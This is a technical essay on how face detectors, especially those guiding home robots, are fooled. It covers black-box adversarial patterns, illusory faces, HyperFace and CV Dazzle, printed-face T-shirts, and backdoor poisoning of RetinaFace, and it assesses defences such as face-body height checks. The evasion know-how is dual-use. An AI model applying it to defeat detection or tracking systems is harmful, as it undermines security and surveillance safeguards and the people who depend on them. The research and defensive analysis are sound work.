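Step size affected how the result looked. Steps of 5% towards the cover took a long time and left a faint shadow of a face, probably because they changed the whole picture gradually, much like the failed blend. With steps of 70%, two accepted changes leave a pixel with only 9% of its original difference from white, while its neighbours may stay dark. This produced a scatter of dots that the researchers compared to abstract art.

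One run of a few hours with a white cover produced the study's main figures. On the real tablet, the detector found a face in one image from that run 97% of the time, and in another, which had moved further towards white, 70% of the time. McCoyd and Wagner say both were easier for people to notice than the patterns that worked only as files.

The same search failed with granite. The researchers stopped recognising a face only after about 9,000 iterations, but the detection rate on the real tablet had already dropped to zero after 6,000. So the camera version worked with only one of the two covers they tried, the one less useful for hiding. A granite pattern might pass for stone, but a white panel covered in dots is an odd thing to carry, even if nobody sees a face in it.

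To check their simulation, McCoyd and Wagner ran 1,200 images through it and showed each one 100 times on the real tablet. The real detection rate was generally no higher than the simulated one, and often much lower. The simulation can therefore rule out many bad patterns, but the patterns that pass still need testing with a real camera.

### A tablet in a box

According to the study's abstract, the images fool face detection "even when they are printed and then photographed". But McCoyd and Wagner's reported experiment used a tablet, and they write that they concentrated on a flat display hidden in a notebook cover. The Register's *Top facial recognition algo joins the dots and sees pretend people*, from August 2016, repeated the abstract's claim and gave the 97% figure for a printed image.

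The 97% figure doesn't apply to printed versions, because a screen produces its own light, while paper depends on the lamps in the room and picks up shadows. Printers also change the contrast. A printed version might still work, perhaps after someone measures these effects and repeats the search.

McCoyd and Wagner also claim in the abstract that "no human would consider" the images to be faces, but they were the only people who judged them. Their judgment is some evidence for the claim, because they knew that each picture had started as a face and where the eyes had been, so they should have seen a face more quickly than a stranger would. But they also wanted the method to work. And a guard might become suspicious of a strange pattern without seeing a face in it.

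Measuring how much the pixels have changed can't show whether strangers would see a face in the dots. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021) used survey data to find out how visible such attacks are to people. The standard measures of pixel change did not rise in line with what people noticed. The survey can't answer the question about the dots either, because it dealt with altered photographs of faces.

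McCoyd and Wagner didn't test the pattern on a robot, and their tablet box avoided most of the difficulties a robot would add. The pattern was about 384 pixels wide in the camera image and filled most of its height. With a focal length of 600 pixels, as in the earlier examples, a pattern 15 cm wide would have to be only 23 cm from the lens to look that big. At one metre it would be 90 pixels wide, less than one camera pixel for each of its 96 columns, so neighbouring dots would merge. The cascade might still accept it, because merging dots doesn't change the average brightness of an area, but nobody has tested this. The search had also prepared the pattern for only one distance and angle.

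If a pattern did survive all this, even the version detected in 70% of frames would probably be steady enough to turn a robot. At 30 frames per second, the robot would miss the pattern in nine frames each second and steer by the other 21.

The study also didn't test face recognition. McCoyd and Wagner hoped that later work would disguise a particular authorised person's face, so that a notebook cover could open a door or unlock a computer, but they describe their result as a first step. Their patterns might distract a robot that follows anyone, but probably not one that follows only its owner. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) lists a physical attack that achieves impersonation, but it is a white-box attack, which requires knowledge of the model's internals.

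### Later searches and newer detectors

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the tablet experiment or tried the same search on a current robot detector such as YuNet or BlazeFace. Searching with yes-or-no answers has worked well elsewhere, mostly on image classifiers, which name the object in a picture. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the best-known method, the Boundary Attack. Like the tablet experiment, it takes random steps and discards those that no longer fool the model. The changes it found were about as small as those found by methods that calculate gradients from inside the model.

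This takes many attempts, up to hundreds of thousands of updates according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). *ADBA* (2024) describes a method that needs fewer. To compare two ways of changing an image, it tries both at the same approximate distance and, if only one fools the model, prefers that one. It doesn't calculate exactly how far each must go to succeed. Using fewer queries matters most against a closed system that limits or records them. An attacker who has downloaded a robot's detector can run it as often as they like.

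The evidence for face detectors is thinner. In MacDonald's hobby project *Adversarial Faces* (2020), a program searched for patterns that fool the HOG face detector in the software library dlib. MacDonald found that the detector detected a face in a picture of its own template, which shows only the directions of edges and isn't obviously a face to people. His program then moved, turned and resized six copies of this picture to maximize the number of detections. This number guides the search better than a yes or no because it can rise step by step. MacDonald disguised the result by hand, and the detector found four or five faces on mock-up masks with the design. He doesn't report asking anyone else what they saw.

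Neural detectors also accept images that people wouldn't take for faces. From the same two image collections, Natsume and colleagues gathered 77,885 false faces that a neural detector had accepted, three times as many as from the cascade. A search might therefore find such patterns on purpose, although nobody has shown that they would still work when seen through a camera. But *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019) describes a patch that a computer had optimised to stop neural detectors from finding faces. The patch looked like a person and caused false positives itself. If that is typical, a strong false face for a neural detector may tend to look like a face to people too.

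An attacker who can tamper with the training data doesn't need to search for an image that the detector mistakes for a face. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection*, pasted a chosen pattern into training images for the neural detector RetinaFace and labelled it as a face. The trained detector then treated the pattern as a face. The pattern can look like anything, but the attacker needs access to the data before the developer trains the detector, which is far more access than McCoyd and Wagner assumed.

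Developers can use the same kind of search to improve a detector. Machado, Correia and Romero (2014), in *Improving Face Detection*, evolved images that fooled a cascade, added them to its training data as examples of non-faces, and retrained it. Across 30 separate runs, the retrained cascades made 25% fewer false detections on average on ordinary test pictures, and the number of real faces they found fell only from 852 to 844 out of 902. An attacker could still run a new search against the retrained detector, and the tests on ordinary pictures didn't measure whether that search would fail.

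## Objects and drawings that neural detectors take for faces

The neural detectors in current robots learn what to measure, whereas the designers of the Viola-Jones cascade chose what it measures. The basic operation in these networks is the convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixel values under the grid by the weights and adds up the products. The sums form a new map, which the next layer processes in the same way. During training, a program runs the network on labelled photographs, computes the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Cog's 23 brightness relations list the properties a drawing has to keep to be taken for a face. Nobody can read such a list from a trained network, so researchers have to show it pictures and count its mistakes.

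### A hundred thousand candidate boxes

*RetinaFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector that researchers still use for comparison. For an image of 640 by 640 pixels, it starts from 102,300 candidate boxes, called anchors. These are squares of 15 sizes, from 16 to 406 pixels wide, each size about a quarter larger than the last. The network computes five maps of the image, from fine to coarse, and places anchors of three sizes at every point of each map. The finest map has the smallest anchors. It has 160 by 160 points and therefore 76,800 anchors, three quarters of the total. These small anchors risk more false positives, which Deng and colleagues accept because the detector would miss tiny faces without them.

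For each anchor, the network outputs a confidence score, a correction to the position and size of the box, and five facial points. The score comes from two numbers, *z*₁ for "face" and *z*₀ for "not a face":

*p* = e^*z*₁ / (e^*z*₁ + e^*z*₀).

If *z*₁ is larger by 2, the score is 0.88, and if it is larger by 5, the score is 0.99. The score depends only on this difference. The probabilities of "face" and "not a face" always add up to 1, and the detector has no third output for a picture unlike anything in the training data.

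Neighbouring anchors usually respond to the same face, so the program merges overlapping boxes that pass the threshold. It measures overlap as intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two equal squares, one shifted sideways by a third of its width, overlap by 0.5. RetinaFace merges boxes that overlap by more than 0.4.

Training uses the same overlap measure. An anchor counts as a face if it overlaps a labelled face by more than 0.5 and as background if the overlap is below 0.3. The program ignores anchors in between. Over 99% of anchors are background, and most are easy to tell from a face. The program therefore sorts the background anchors by the network's current error and trains on those with the largest errors, using at least three for every face anchor. The later stages of a cascade are trained on similarly difficult background.

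But the background comes from the same photographs as the faces. Deng and colleagues trained their detector on *WIDER FACE* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2015), a collection built from web searches for 60 kinds of event. It has 32,203 images and 393,703 labelled faces, and its makers removed every picture without a human face. The detector therefore learned "not a face" mostly from the clothes, hands, furniture and streets around people, and probably from very few close-ups of power sockets. *Pushing the Limits of Unconstrained Face Detection* (2018) criticised face datasets generally for leaving out pictures without human faces, and added "distractor" pictures to its test set, some with animal faces and some with no face at all.

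Raising the threshold to exclude false faces would probably make a robot lose the faces of Black people first. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled 16,256 WIDER FACE images by perceived ethnicity and sex and trained a YOLO-family detector on them. The detector performed notably worse on the faces of Black people.

### Five thousand faces in things

People see faces in sockets, coffee stains and wood grain, an effect called pareidolia. In *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) collected five thousand pictures of such faces to test whether a face detector responds to them too. They searched LAION-5B, a set of billions of captioned web images, with phrases such as "accidental faces". One annotator then removed pictures of real people and animals and drew a box around each illusory face, and the researchers checked the results. The annotator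 judged 47% of the faces to be accidental, so the collection also includes many objects designed to look like faces.

The search terms are more likely to find strong illusions, because somebody usually had to notice the face before mentioning it in a caption. Ordinary objects in a room should therefore fool a detector less often than these pictures do.

Hamilton and colleagues tested RetinaFace with two different networks inside it and reported average precision. To calculate this, a program gradually lowers the detection threshold and records the share of illusory faces found so far and the share of detections that are on one. Average precision combines these two shares across all thresholds, and 100% would mean that the detector found every illusory face before it made any other detection. It is not the share of pictures in which the detector reported a face. The researchers also trained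 the detectors for ten more rounds, replacing 90% of the usual pictures with a new kind.

| Extra training | Small network (MobileNet) | Larger network (ResNet50) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces, as a control | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

For comparison, Deng and colleagues' full-size RetinaFace scored 91.4% on the hardest real faces in WIDER FACE. Detectors trained only on people mostly failed to detect the illusory faces, even at low thresholds. The small network, which is closer to what a robot would run, responded to them more than the larger one.

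Training on animal pictures had the largest effect of any method that didn't use illusory faces directly. The pictures covered 334 species, which vary far more in shape and colour than people do. Hamilton and colleagues also tried distorting the human pictures. Motion blur, random noise, fog and a filter that keeps only edges helped slightly, but most other distortions didn't help. Variety in the faces seems to matter more than image quality.

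Training on animal faces reportedly closed about half the gap between a detector trained on people and one trained on illusory faces. This is correct for the larger network, which scored 3.6% when trained on people, 15.4% with animal faces and 27.1% with illusory faces. For the smaller network, animal faces closed only 29% of the gap. Both networks improved, which is consistent with results from a commercial system. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) reports that most of the false positives from Amazon's Rekognition service on a large image collection were animal faces.

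Hamilton and colleagues suggest that people see faces in objects partly because their ancestors needed to spot animals. Their experiment can't test this evolutionary explanation, but it shows that a detector with a wider definition of a face mistakes more objects for faces. If a company trained a home robot to look at cats and dogs as well as people, the robot would probably also look at more objects such as electrical sockets.

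### Why medium-coarse noise works best

If people see faces so readily, it is odd that they don't see them in every carpet. Hamilton and colleagues offer two mathematical models of this. In the simpler one to follow, a face has four regions, for two eyes, a nose and a mouth. Each region must contain exactly one feature of the right kind and none of the three wrong kinds. Features of each kind turn up at random, on average λ per region. The chance of exactly one is λe^−λ and the chance of none is e^−λ, so a single region is right with probability λe^−4λ, and the whole face appears with probability

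*P* = λ⁴e^−16λ.

The number of faces peaks at 72 per million random images when λ = 0.25, where each region contains an average of one feature of any kind. It drops to about 3 per million at λ = 0.05, because most regions are empty, and to about 0.1 per million at λ = 1, because nearly every region contains something that doesn't belong there.

The other model builds a random image by adding up patterns of increasing fineness, each with a random strength. For one pattern, the probability of a match is

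*P* = exp(−*a*²/2(σ² + γ²)) / √(2π(σ² + γ²)),

where *a* is the strength that pattern has in the target face, σ is the spread of the random strengths, and γ is how much deviation the detector tolerates. The probabilities for all the patterns multiply. With too few patterns, the image is too smooth to contain a face. Each additional pattern allows more detail but is also one more thing that has to match by chance. So this model predicts a peak as well.

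To test the prediction, Hamilton and colleagues had 14 people count faces in random noise at nine levels of fineness, 270 pictures each. Everyone's counts peaked at a medium level. They spent almost as long on the finest noise, so they hadn't given up. The researchers asked them to count any kind of face and told them there were no correct answers, which may have raised the counts but doesn't explain a peak in the middle.

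The retrained detectors showed the same peak on 5,000 noise pictures, and so did the Viola-Jones cascade. The researchers counted every neural-network detection with a confidence above 10%, a very low threshold, so the result indicates which textures are most likely to contain a chance face, but not how often a robot with a normal threshold would turn towards one.

### Counting detections, and asking for a description

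Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, cut each illusory face out of the same pictures with a narrow margin and ran a version of RetinaFace on the cut-outs. The detector found a face in 51 of 4,522, or 1.1%. The rate was 2.5% for cut-outs that the original annotator had called human-like and 0.7% for the others. These percentages can't be compared with Hamilton and colleagues' average precision, which is calculated across all thresholds.

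Among objects that resembled a cartoon face, the rate was only 0.1%, or about one in 700. Though they weren't drawings, these objects had the simple eyes and mouth of a marker sketch, so the low rate suggests that Doyle's drawing would have been less likely to fool a modern detector than to fool his cascade. But Chen and colleagues don't report how often RetinaFace accepts real faces cropped as tightly, so part of the low rate could come from the cropping.

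The researchers also ran YOLOv8, a general object detector, which reported a person in 8.6% of the cut-outs. These mistakes had nothing to do with the illusory faces. On 400 pictures from which they had also cut a piece without any face, YOLOv8 reported a person in 6.25% of the illusory faces and 6.5% of the background pieces.

Chen and colleagues ran the same kind of check on models that connect images with language. They asked each model whether a cut-out showed a human, animal, cartoon or alien face, or none of these. The table gives the share of "human" answers for 400 objects in which people had seen a non-human face, and for three controls: a piece of background, the same cut-out with its tiles shuffled, and a patch of its average colour.

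| Model | Illusory face | Background | Shuffled | One colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 31.0% |

Only LLaVA-1.5 was responding to the face, although Qwen2-VL looks just as easy to fool in the first column. Qwen2-VL labeled every blank patch "human". When the researchers prompted it for an open-ended description of 20 of these patches, it described a person each time, and it did the same when they sent no image.

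The wording of the question affected the answers almost as much as the picture did. When the question used bare category names instead of phrases like "a human face", LLaVA-1.5 called only 11.0% of the illusory faces human, and Qwen2-VL 8.8%. The models tested were small and released between 2021 and 2025, and larger current ones may do better. A programmer who wants to use such a model to confirm doubtful detections should first test it on images without faces, such as a blank wall.

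Not every network differs from people in this way. According to *Diamonds in the Sky* (2026), a paper on animals seen in clouds, Gupta and Dobs showed that networks trained both to identify faces and to categorise objects can develop human-like pareidolia. As with Hamilton and colleagues' animals, the result depended on what the network had to learn.

### Confident answers to meaningless pictures

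One explanation for false faces goes back to *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). The researchers searched for images that image-classifying networks would score highly, either by evolving the images or by following the gradient of the score. The results were often unrecognisable to people, yet the networks labelled them with 99.99% confidence. For example, a network classified an image that looked like television static as a lion.

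Training corrects a network only for errors on the training pictures, so any boundary that separates lions from the other categories in that collection is good enough. A picture unlike any in the collection still falls on one side of the boundary. If it falls far onto the lion side, it gets a high lion score, even though nothing like it was ever labelled a lion. A face detector likewise learns to separate faces from pieces of background in photographs of events, and that training does not ensure that it rejects everything else.

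The argument applies less strongly to face detectors, because they can classify an image as "not a face", while the networks in the 2014 study had to pick a category. Chen and colleagues' results with CLIP, a model that picks the short text that best fits an image, show how much the alternative matters. When the text for the alternative category was "none of the above", CLIP chose that category for 0.5% of shuffled cut-outs. The share rose to 62% when the researchers used several texts for each category and those for the alternative described actual things, such as a texture that is not a face.

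Face detectors learn what non-faces look like from a very large number of background examples, which is probably why they mistake so few ordinary objects for faces. The explanation predicts that some non-faces will be detected as faces, but not that anyone will come across one by accident. It therefore applies more to patterns found by computer search than to everyday objects such as electrical sockets.

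### Different pictures with the same features

The other explanation is that a detector keeps only some of the information in an image. Older detectors turned the picture into a list of features, such as the directions of edges in each small cell, and computed a score from that list alone. Two pictures with the same features therefore get the same score, whatever weights the detector uses and however different the pictures look to people.

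*Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (2012) presents a method for reconstructing a natural-looking image that would produce a given set of features. A car detector that used edge directions (HOG) had found a car in a picture of a lake, and the reconstructed image showed something that looked like a car. The follow-up, *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015), applied the method to the most confident false alarms of a well-known detector and found that, in the reconstructions, they closely resembled correct detections. It concluded that better learning methods or more data would probably not remove these errors, because the features no longer contained the information needed to tell the false alarms from real objects.

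That conclusion was reasonable for HOG, whose features are fixed, but it doesn't apply to neural detectors, which learn their features. Hamilton and colleagues changed what their detectors accepted by changing only the training pictures. When they plotted the features of a network trained on animal and illusory faces, those two kinds clustered together, away from human faces. A similar grouping in detectors trained only on people would help explain why they rarely accept illusory faces, but a two-dimensional plot of one retrained network is weak evidence that it exists.

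Neural detectors still mistake things that resemble faces for real ones. *CMS-RCNN* (2016) examined the 20 most confident false positives of a neural detector on WIDER FACE. Most were real faces that the annotators had missed. The others all had a face-like pattern and the shape of a human body.

The body may matter as much as the face to a detector. Deng and colleagues graded the training faces in WIDER FACE by how well a person could mark the eyes, nose and mouth. In the lowest grade, which has 94,095 of about 199,000 faces, people could tell that there was a face only from its surroundings. RetinaFace also has extra layers that base each score on a wider area of the image. A detector trained this way is likely to use shoulders and hair as evidence. A face pattern should then fool it more often on something shaped like a person than on a bare wall, though none of these studies tested that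 directly.

### Whether a poster counts as a face

Detecting a face in a socket or a lake is an error by any standard. Detecting one in a printed photograph may or may not be an error, depending on what the annotators labeled as a face.

Yang and colleagues' policy for WIDER FACE was to label "all the recognizable faces", with a tight box around the forehead, chin and cheeks. One person labelled each face and two others checked it. The policy covers hidden faces and very small ones but doesn't mention posters, statues or drawings, so taken literally it includes a portrait on a poster.

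The older test set FDDB, a collection of news photographs, has more detailed rules. Jain and Learned-Miller, in *FDDB*, had several people vote on doubtful cases and reject a face if neither eye was visible or if they couldn't estimate its position, size or orientation. A portrait on a placard passes these tests, and the guidelines don't specify whether the face has to belong to somebody present. *RefineFace* (2019) used a corrected version of FDDB because the original left many faces unlabelled, so detectors were penalised for finding them.

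Each annotator probably decided case by case whether to label the faces on posters. Labelled posters train the detector to accept printed faces, while unlabelled ones train it strongly to reject them. This is because the training program treats an unlabelled poster as background and, when the detector gives it a high score, selects it as one of the worst errors.

Even perfectly consistent labels might not have enabled a detector to distinguish prints from people. Every training face is part of a flat picture, and a good print, photographed straight on in even light, produces nearly the same pixels as the person would. The only differences are small clues such as gloss, a paper edge or printer dots. Half of the faces in WIDER FACE are between 10 and 50 pixels high, and most of these clues are lost at that size.

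A detector that draws a box around a printed portrait is usually correct under the rules its annotators followed. The mistake comes later, when the steering code treats the box as a living person, even though nobody had asked the annotators to mark whether a face belonged to a living person.

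## False faces on clothing

When somebody wears a printed face, a robot usually has both a real face and a false one in the frame and has to choose between them. HyperFace, by the artist Adam Harvey, is an abstract printed textile in which one particular detector finds many faces. A research group in Darmstadt printed realistic portraits on T-shirts, and the three detectors it tested found nearly all of them.

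### A textile full of decoys

Harvey designed HyperFace in 2015, and it appeared as a textile print at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2017. It contains idealised versions of the light and dark areas that the Haar cascade uses to detect a face. Doyle's marker drawing fooled the same detector. Harvey explains in *HyperFace* that many programs need only one face and keep the one with the highest confidence score, so the garment can leave the wearer's face visible as long as it puts a higher-scoring one next to it.

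Harvey also writes that the pattern lowers the real face's score, but a cascade scores each window only from the pixels inside it, so a scarf below the chin can change the face's ranking but not its score. In his test photograph, the model's real face scored low compared with the false faces, and he takes this as proof that the pattern works. But the pose, hair or lighting probably caused the low score, and an ordinary frontal face might have outscored the scarf.

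The number of faces found also depends on the settings. For one demonstration, Harvey started the search window at the minimum of 24 pixels and enlarged it by only 5% per step, because some of the false faces are small. This gives about 60 window sizes between 24 and 480 pixels, compared with about 14 with steps of 25%. His picture also marks "possible faces", which are detections without the overlapping neighbours that a program normally requires. A robot with stricter settings would find fewer faces.

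Small false faces are also hard to detect from a distance. With the focal length of 600 pixels used in the earlier examples, a false face 3 cm wide fills a 24-pixel window only within 75 cm of the camera. At that range the wearer's real face is 120 pixels wide, so a robot that picks the largest box ignores the scarf. A robot that picks the highest score could choose the false face, which would be the more dangerous mistake. Because the false face is a fifth of the width the robot assumes, a robot set to stop at 1 m would drive to within 20 cm of the wearer.

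Harvey treats "highest confidence" and "largest face" as the same preference, but they are different rules. In the Python code he gives for testing his other designs, OpenCV's cascade returns the position and size of each face but no confidence score. The easiest way for a robot built on code like that to choose a face would be by size, which favours a small decoy only if it is much closer to the camera than the real face.

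Statewatch's *Anti-surveillance clothing aims to hide wearers from facial recognition* relays a different explanation, that the pattern overwhelms a system with thousands of false hits. That might work against a system that stores every face it finds. A robot that keeps only one face would discard the other hits, but its choice could jump from one false face to another between frames and make its head twitch.

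Harvey says that the patterns he shows apply only to the Haar cascade and that he has not tested them on anything else. He didn't sell the textile because its value as camouflage was "temporary and has now passed". He argues that it worked because so many systems used the same ready-trained cascade that a pattern that fooled one would fool them all. This is no longer true of surveillance cameras, but some hobby robots, such as Ricardo, still use a cascade. HyperFace might still distract a robot that runs the frontal-face version Harvey designed for.

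### Hiding the real face

Harvey's earlier project, CV Dazzle, began in 2010 as his master's thesis at New York University and has the opposite aim of making the detector miss the real face. Make-up and hair reverse the light and dark areas that the cascade is trained to match, for example by covering part of the bridge of the nose. CV Dazzle therefore changes the figure itself rather than the background around it, as HyperFace does.

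In *CV Dazzle*, Harvey gives results for five looks against four of OpenCV's face-detection cascades. The looks blocked detection in 19 of the 20 combinations, but the cascade for faces in profile still detected the first look. The tests used still photographs lit like passport pictures, and Harvey warns that light from above moves the shadows and changes the outcome. Since 2016 he has advised against using the five looks, because newer systems use neural networks. In 2020 he designed two more looks for use against those systems.

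Hiding a face from a robot is harder than hiding it in a photograph, because the robot has many chances to detect it. At 30 frames a second, a pattern that hid the face in 70% of frames would still leave nine detections a second, probably enough for the robot to keep following. But a decoy face can fail in some frames and still make the robot turn. When Pollen Robotics' Reachy has no face to follow, its head stays where it is, whereas a decoy gives it somewhere to turn.

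### A hundred printed T-shirts

The annotation rules for common face datasets allow printed portraits to count as faces, so neural detectors should accept a portrait on a shirt as a face. *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022) tested this out of concern for automated border gates, where a traveller with a stolen passport could open a jacket to reveal the owner's face printed on a shirt.

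The researchers generated 150 faces by computer and kept 100, chosen for a good spread of sex, age and skin tone. They printed each face on a white T-shirt, covering most of the shirt. Eight people modelled the shirts, and at least two people wore each one. They were photographed in eight poses, which included looking to each side, pulling the shirt flat, wearing a medical-style mask and covering the face with both hands. This produced 1,608 photographs, 201 for each pose.

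Three detectors, dlib, MTCNN and RetinaFace, searched every photograph for both the wearer's face and the printed one. In every pose, they found the printed face in more than 99% of cases on average. The next table shows how many faces they found in the 201 photographs in which the wearer covered their own face.

| Detector | Printed face found | Real face found |
|---|---|---|
| dlib | 197 | 1 |
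| MTCNN | 200 | 21 |
| RetinaFace | 201 | 24 |

On average, the detectors found 99.2% of the printed faces and 7.6% of the real ones. A mask was much less effective than hands at hiding a real face. MTCNN and RetinaFace still found every masked face, and dlib found 92%.

The conditions favoured detection. The wearers stood in front of a plain white wall, lit by two studio lamps, and filled the picture from head to waist. A robot in a dim corridor would see a smaller, darker and more creased print. The team also didn't test YuNet or BlazeFace, the detectors common in current robots. Researchers could test both on the existing photographs, which Hochschule Darmstadt provides on request as the *T-shirt Face Presentation Attack (TFPA) database*.

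A shirt printed with the owner's face could also fool a robot that follows only its owner. Ibsen and colleagues cropped the printed faces and tested them on two recognition systems, the open-source ArcFace and a commercial product. They set each system to wrongly match only one in a thousand comparisons between different people. When the stored picture was the one on the shirt, ArcFace matched 98.9% of the prints and the commercial system 99.6%. With other pictures of the same face, the rates were 92.7% and 96.7%. These other pictures were computer-made variations with, for example, a different age or smile, so they may resemble the print more closely than two real photographs of one person resemble each other.

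### Which face the robot follows

At a border gate, a system that finds two faces can take another picture or call an officer. A robot in a living room often sees two faces, so it needs a rule for picking one. According to Pollen Robotics, Reachy ignores faces below a minimum size and turns its neck to centre the largest of the rest. Other software lets the programmer choose the rule. Transloadit's *Exploring the new 'faces' parameter in image face detection* (2019) describes separate settings for the largest face and the most confidently detected face, and notes that these can be different faces.

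Suppose a person stands 2 m from a robot whose camera points straight ahead at a height of 1.25 m, again with a focal length of 600 pixels. The person's face is 15 cm wide and centred 1.60 m above the floor. The printed face is 30 cm wide and centred at 1.15 m. These measurements are invented, but the scores in the table are dlib's averages from the T-shirt study, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Real face | Printed face | Robot follows |
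|---|---|---|---|
| Largest box | 45 pixels wide | 90 pixels wide | print |
| Highest score, wearer looking ahead | 0.60 | 0.56 | real face |
| Highest score, wearer looking left | 0.30 | 0.52 | print |
| Nearest to the image centre | 105 pixels away | 30 pixels away | print |
| Nearest to the face followed so far (here the real one) | 0 pixels away | 135 pixels away | real face |

The size rule nearly always selects a print that covers most of a shirt, because the print is larger than the wearer's head and almost equally far away. In the example, the rule also selects the print over the face of anyone else who stands more than 1 m from the robot. The robot still turns in roughly the right direction, because the print and the real face belong to the same person, but it looks too low and underestimates the distance. A robot meant to stay 1 m away stops 2 m away, which is harmless. A print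 smaller than a real face would bring the robot too close, but the size rule selects such a print only if the detector misses the real face.

The score rule makes the robot's choice depend on where the wearer looks. With dlib, the print had the higher average score in seven of the eight poses, since it keeps facing forward when the wearer turns away. With MTCNN and RetinaFace, the average scores of the print and the real face differed by at most 0.01 unless the wearer covered their face. Both faces score close to the maximum with these detectors, so tiny differences determine which one the robot follows, and its gaze might switch between head and chest from one frame to the next. The averages can't show how often this would happen, because the study doesn't report how often the print outscored the real face in the same photograph.

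If a robot tracks the face nearest the centre of its image, the height of its camera affects which face it picks. A tall robot with its camera at head height would pick the real face, while a lower one would pick the face printed on the clothing. The robot then turns to centre the face it has chosen, so it tends to keep tracking that face.

If the robot starts by tracking the real face, a rule that it stays with the previous face helps prevent it from switching to the print. In the example, the robot also drives forward until it is 1 m away. With the real face centred, the middle of the print is then 270 pixels below the centre of the image, so more than half of the print is outside a picture 480 pixels high. But if the wearer covers their face for a moment, the print may be the only face the robot detects. The robot then tracks the print and, under the same rule, keeps tracking it after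 the real face reappears.

*Face tracker 2* (lion mclionhead, 2022), which describes a robot truck that follows a runner, calls choosing a face by size "pretty bad". The builder also tried comparing the pixels of each detected face with those of the face in the previous frame, but when the runner's head turned, the correct match scored about the same as a wrong one. A print on a shirt changes less from frame to frame than a turning head, so this comparison might track the print better than the runner. Maxtronics' *ALFaceDetection API*, the manual for face detection on the small humanoid NAO, describes a tracking mode that can follow a person who looks away, but it reports only one face at a time and can produce more false detections. If it started tracking a print, the rest of the program would receive no other face to choose.

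A robot can also use signs of interest instead of geometry. *Gaze control of robotic head* describes a robot head on which cues such as looking and speaking compete for attention, while habituation reduces attention to whatever has held it for a while. Habituation should help against a print, which doesn't change. The other cues are less reliable, because a printed portrait appears to look at the robot constantly, and when the wearer speaks, the sound comes from almost the same direction as the print.

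### Comparing the heights of face and body

Most methods of presentation attack detection examine only the cropped face. In their first paper, Ibsen and colleagues tested five of them on the T-shirts and reported equal error rates, meaning the error rate when a method is set to accept the same share of false faces as it rejects of real ones. Two existing neural networks, trained on other kinds of attack, had rates between 24% and 26%. The best method, which combined depth measurements with a check for unusual-looking images, had a rate of 12.5%. When set to let 5% of the shirts through, it also rejected 18.5% of real faces, which a robot using it would ignore.

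Cropping an image to the face removes the most obvious clue, that the face is on somebody's chest. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole picture instead. RetinaFace draws boxes around the faces, and the object detector YOLOv7 draws boxes around the people. The program measures the vertical distance between the top of the highest person box and the top of the lowest face box, scales it, and reports an attack if the result exceeds a threshold. A printed face starts much farther down the person's box than a real face, which starts just below the top. The method works whether or not the wearer covers their own face, because it always uses the lowest face.

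The researchers tested the check on the 1,608 T-shirt photographs and on 152 new photographs of 19 people without printed faces, in the same eight poses. A threshold of around 0.3 to 0.4 separated the two groups without error. That is much better than the older methods' error rate of 12.5%, but the comparison isn't exact, because those methods were tested on a different set of 728 real faces. The researchers also chose the best threshold using the same pictures on which they report the result. With only 19 people, a check that wrongly flagged 15% of people would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing them all.

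Even so, the result is convincing for a border gate, since the clue is large and follows from human anatomy. The check also needs no special sensor. But it relies on people appearing one at a time and at a known distance, as they do at a gate.

### Two people and a life-size poster

A robot's problems start with the threshold. Suppose its program divides the distance between the two edges by the height of the person's box, and the threshold is 0.35. The person in the next table is 1.75 m tall. The top of their face box is 5 cm below the top of their head, and the top of the printed face is 40 cm below it. The child is 1.10 m tall and stands at the same distance. All these figures are invented.

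| Scene | Distance between edges | Height of person box | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt, view from head to waist | 0.40 m | 0.80 m | 0.50 | attack |
| T-shirt, whole body in view | 0.40 m | 1.75 m | 0.23 | no attack |
| Adult and child, no printed faces | 0.70 m | 1.75 m | 0.40 | attack |
| Life-size poster of the same adult | 0.05 m | 1.75 m | 0.03 | no attack |

The check catches the T-shirt at a gate but misses it when the robot stands far enough back to see the wearer's legs. A programmer could correct this by lowering the threshold, for example to 0.15, because a real face on a fully visible body scores only 0.03.

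No threshold works when two people are present. With a child and an adult in view, the program compares the child's face with the top of the adult's head, and the result looks more suspicious than the T-shirt does. The same happens when one person sits beside another who is standing. Ibsen and colleagues say they assume a single person, and suggest that a second face or person could count as a sign of an attack. That makes sense at a gate, but a robot that did this in a family home would raise the alarm whenever two people came into the room.

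The obvious repair is to compare each face only with the body it belongs to. ROS already matches faces to bodies, though not to detect attacks. ROS's *hri_face_body_matcher* gives the formula, which uses the distance in the image between the centre of the face and the nose of the body:

confidence = max(0, 1 − *s* × distance / (2 × face size)),

where face size is the diagonal of the face box and *s* is a factor that the user can set. In a crowd, the child's face then goes with the child's body, and the adult's height no longer matters.

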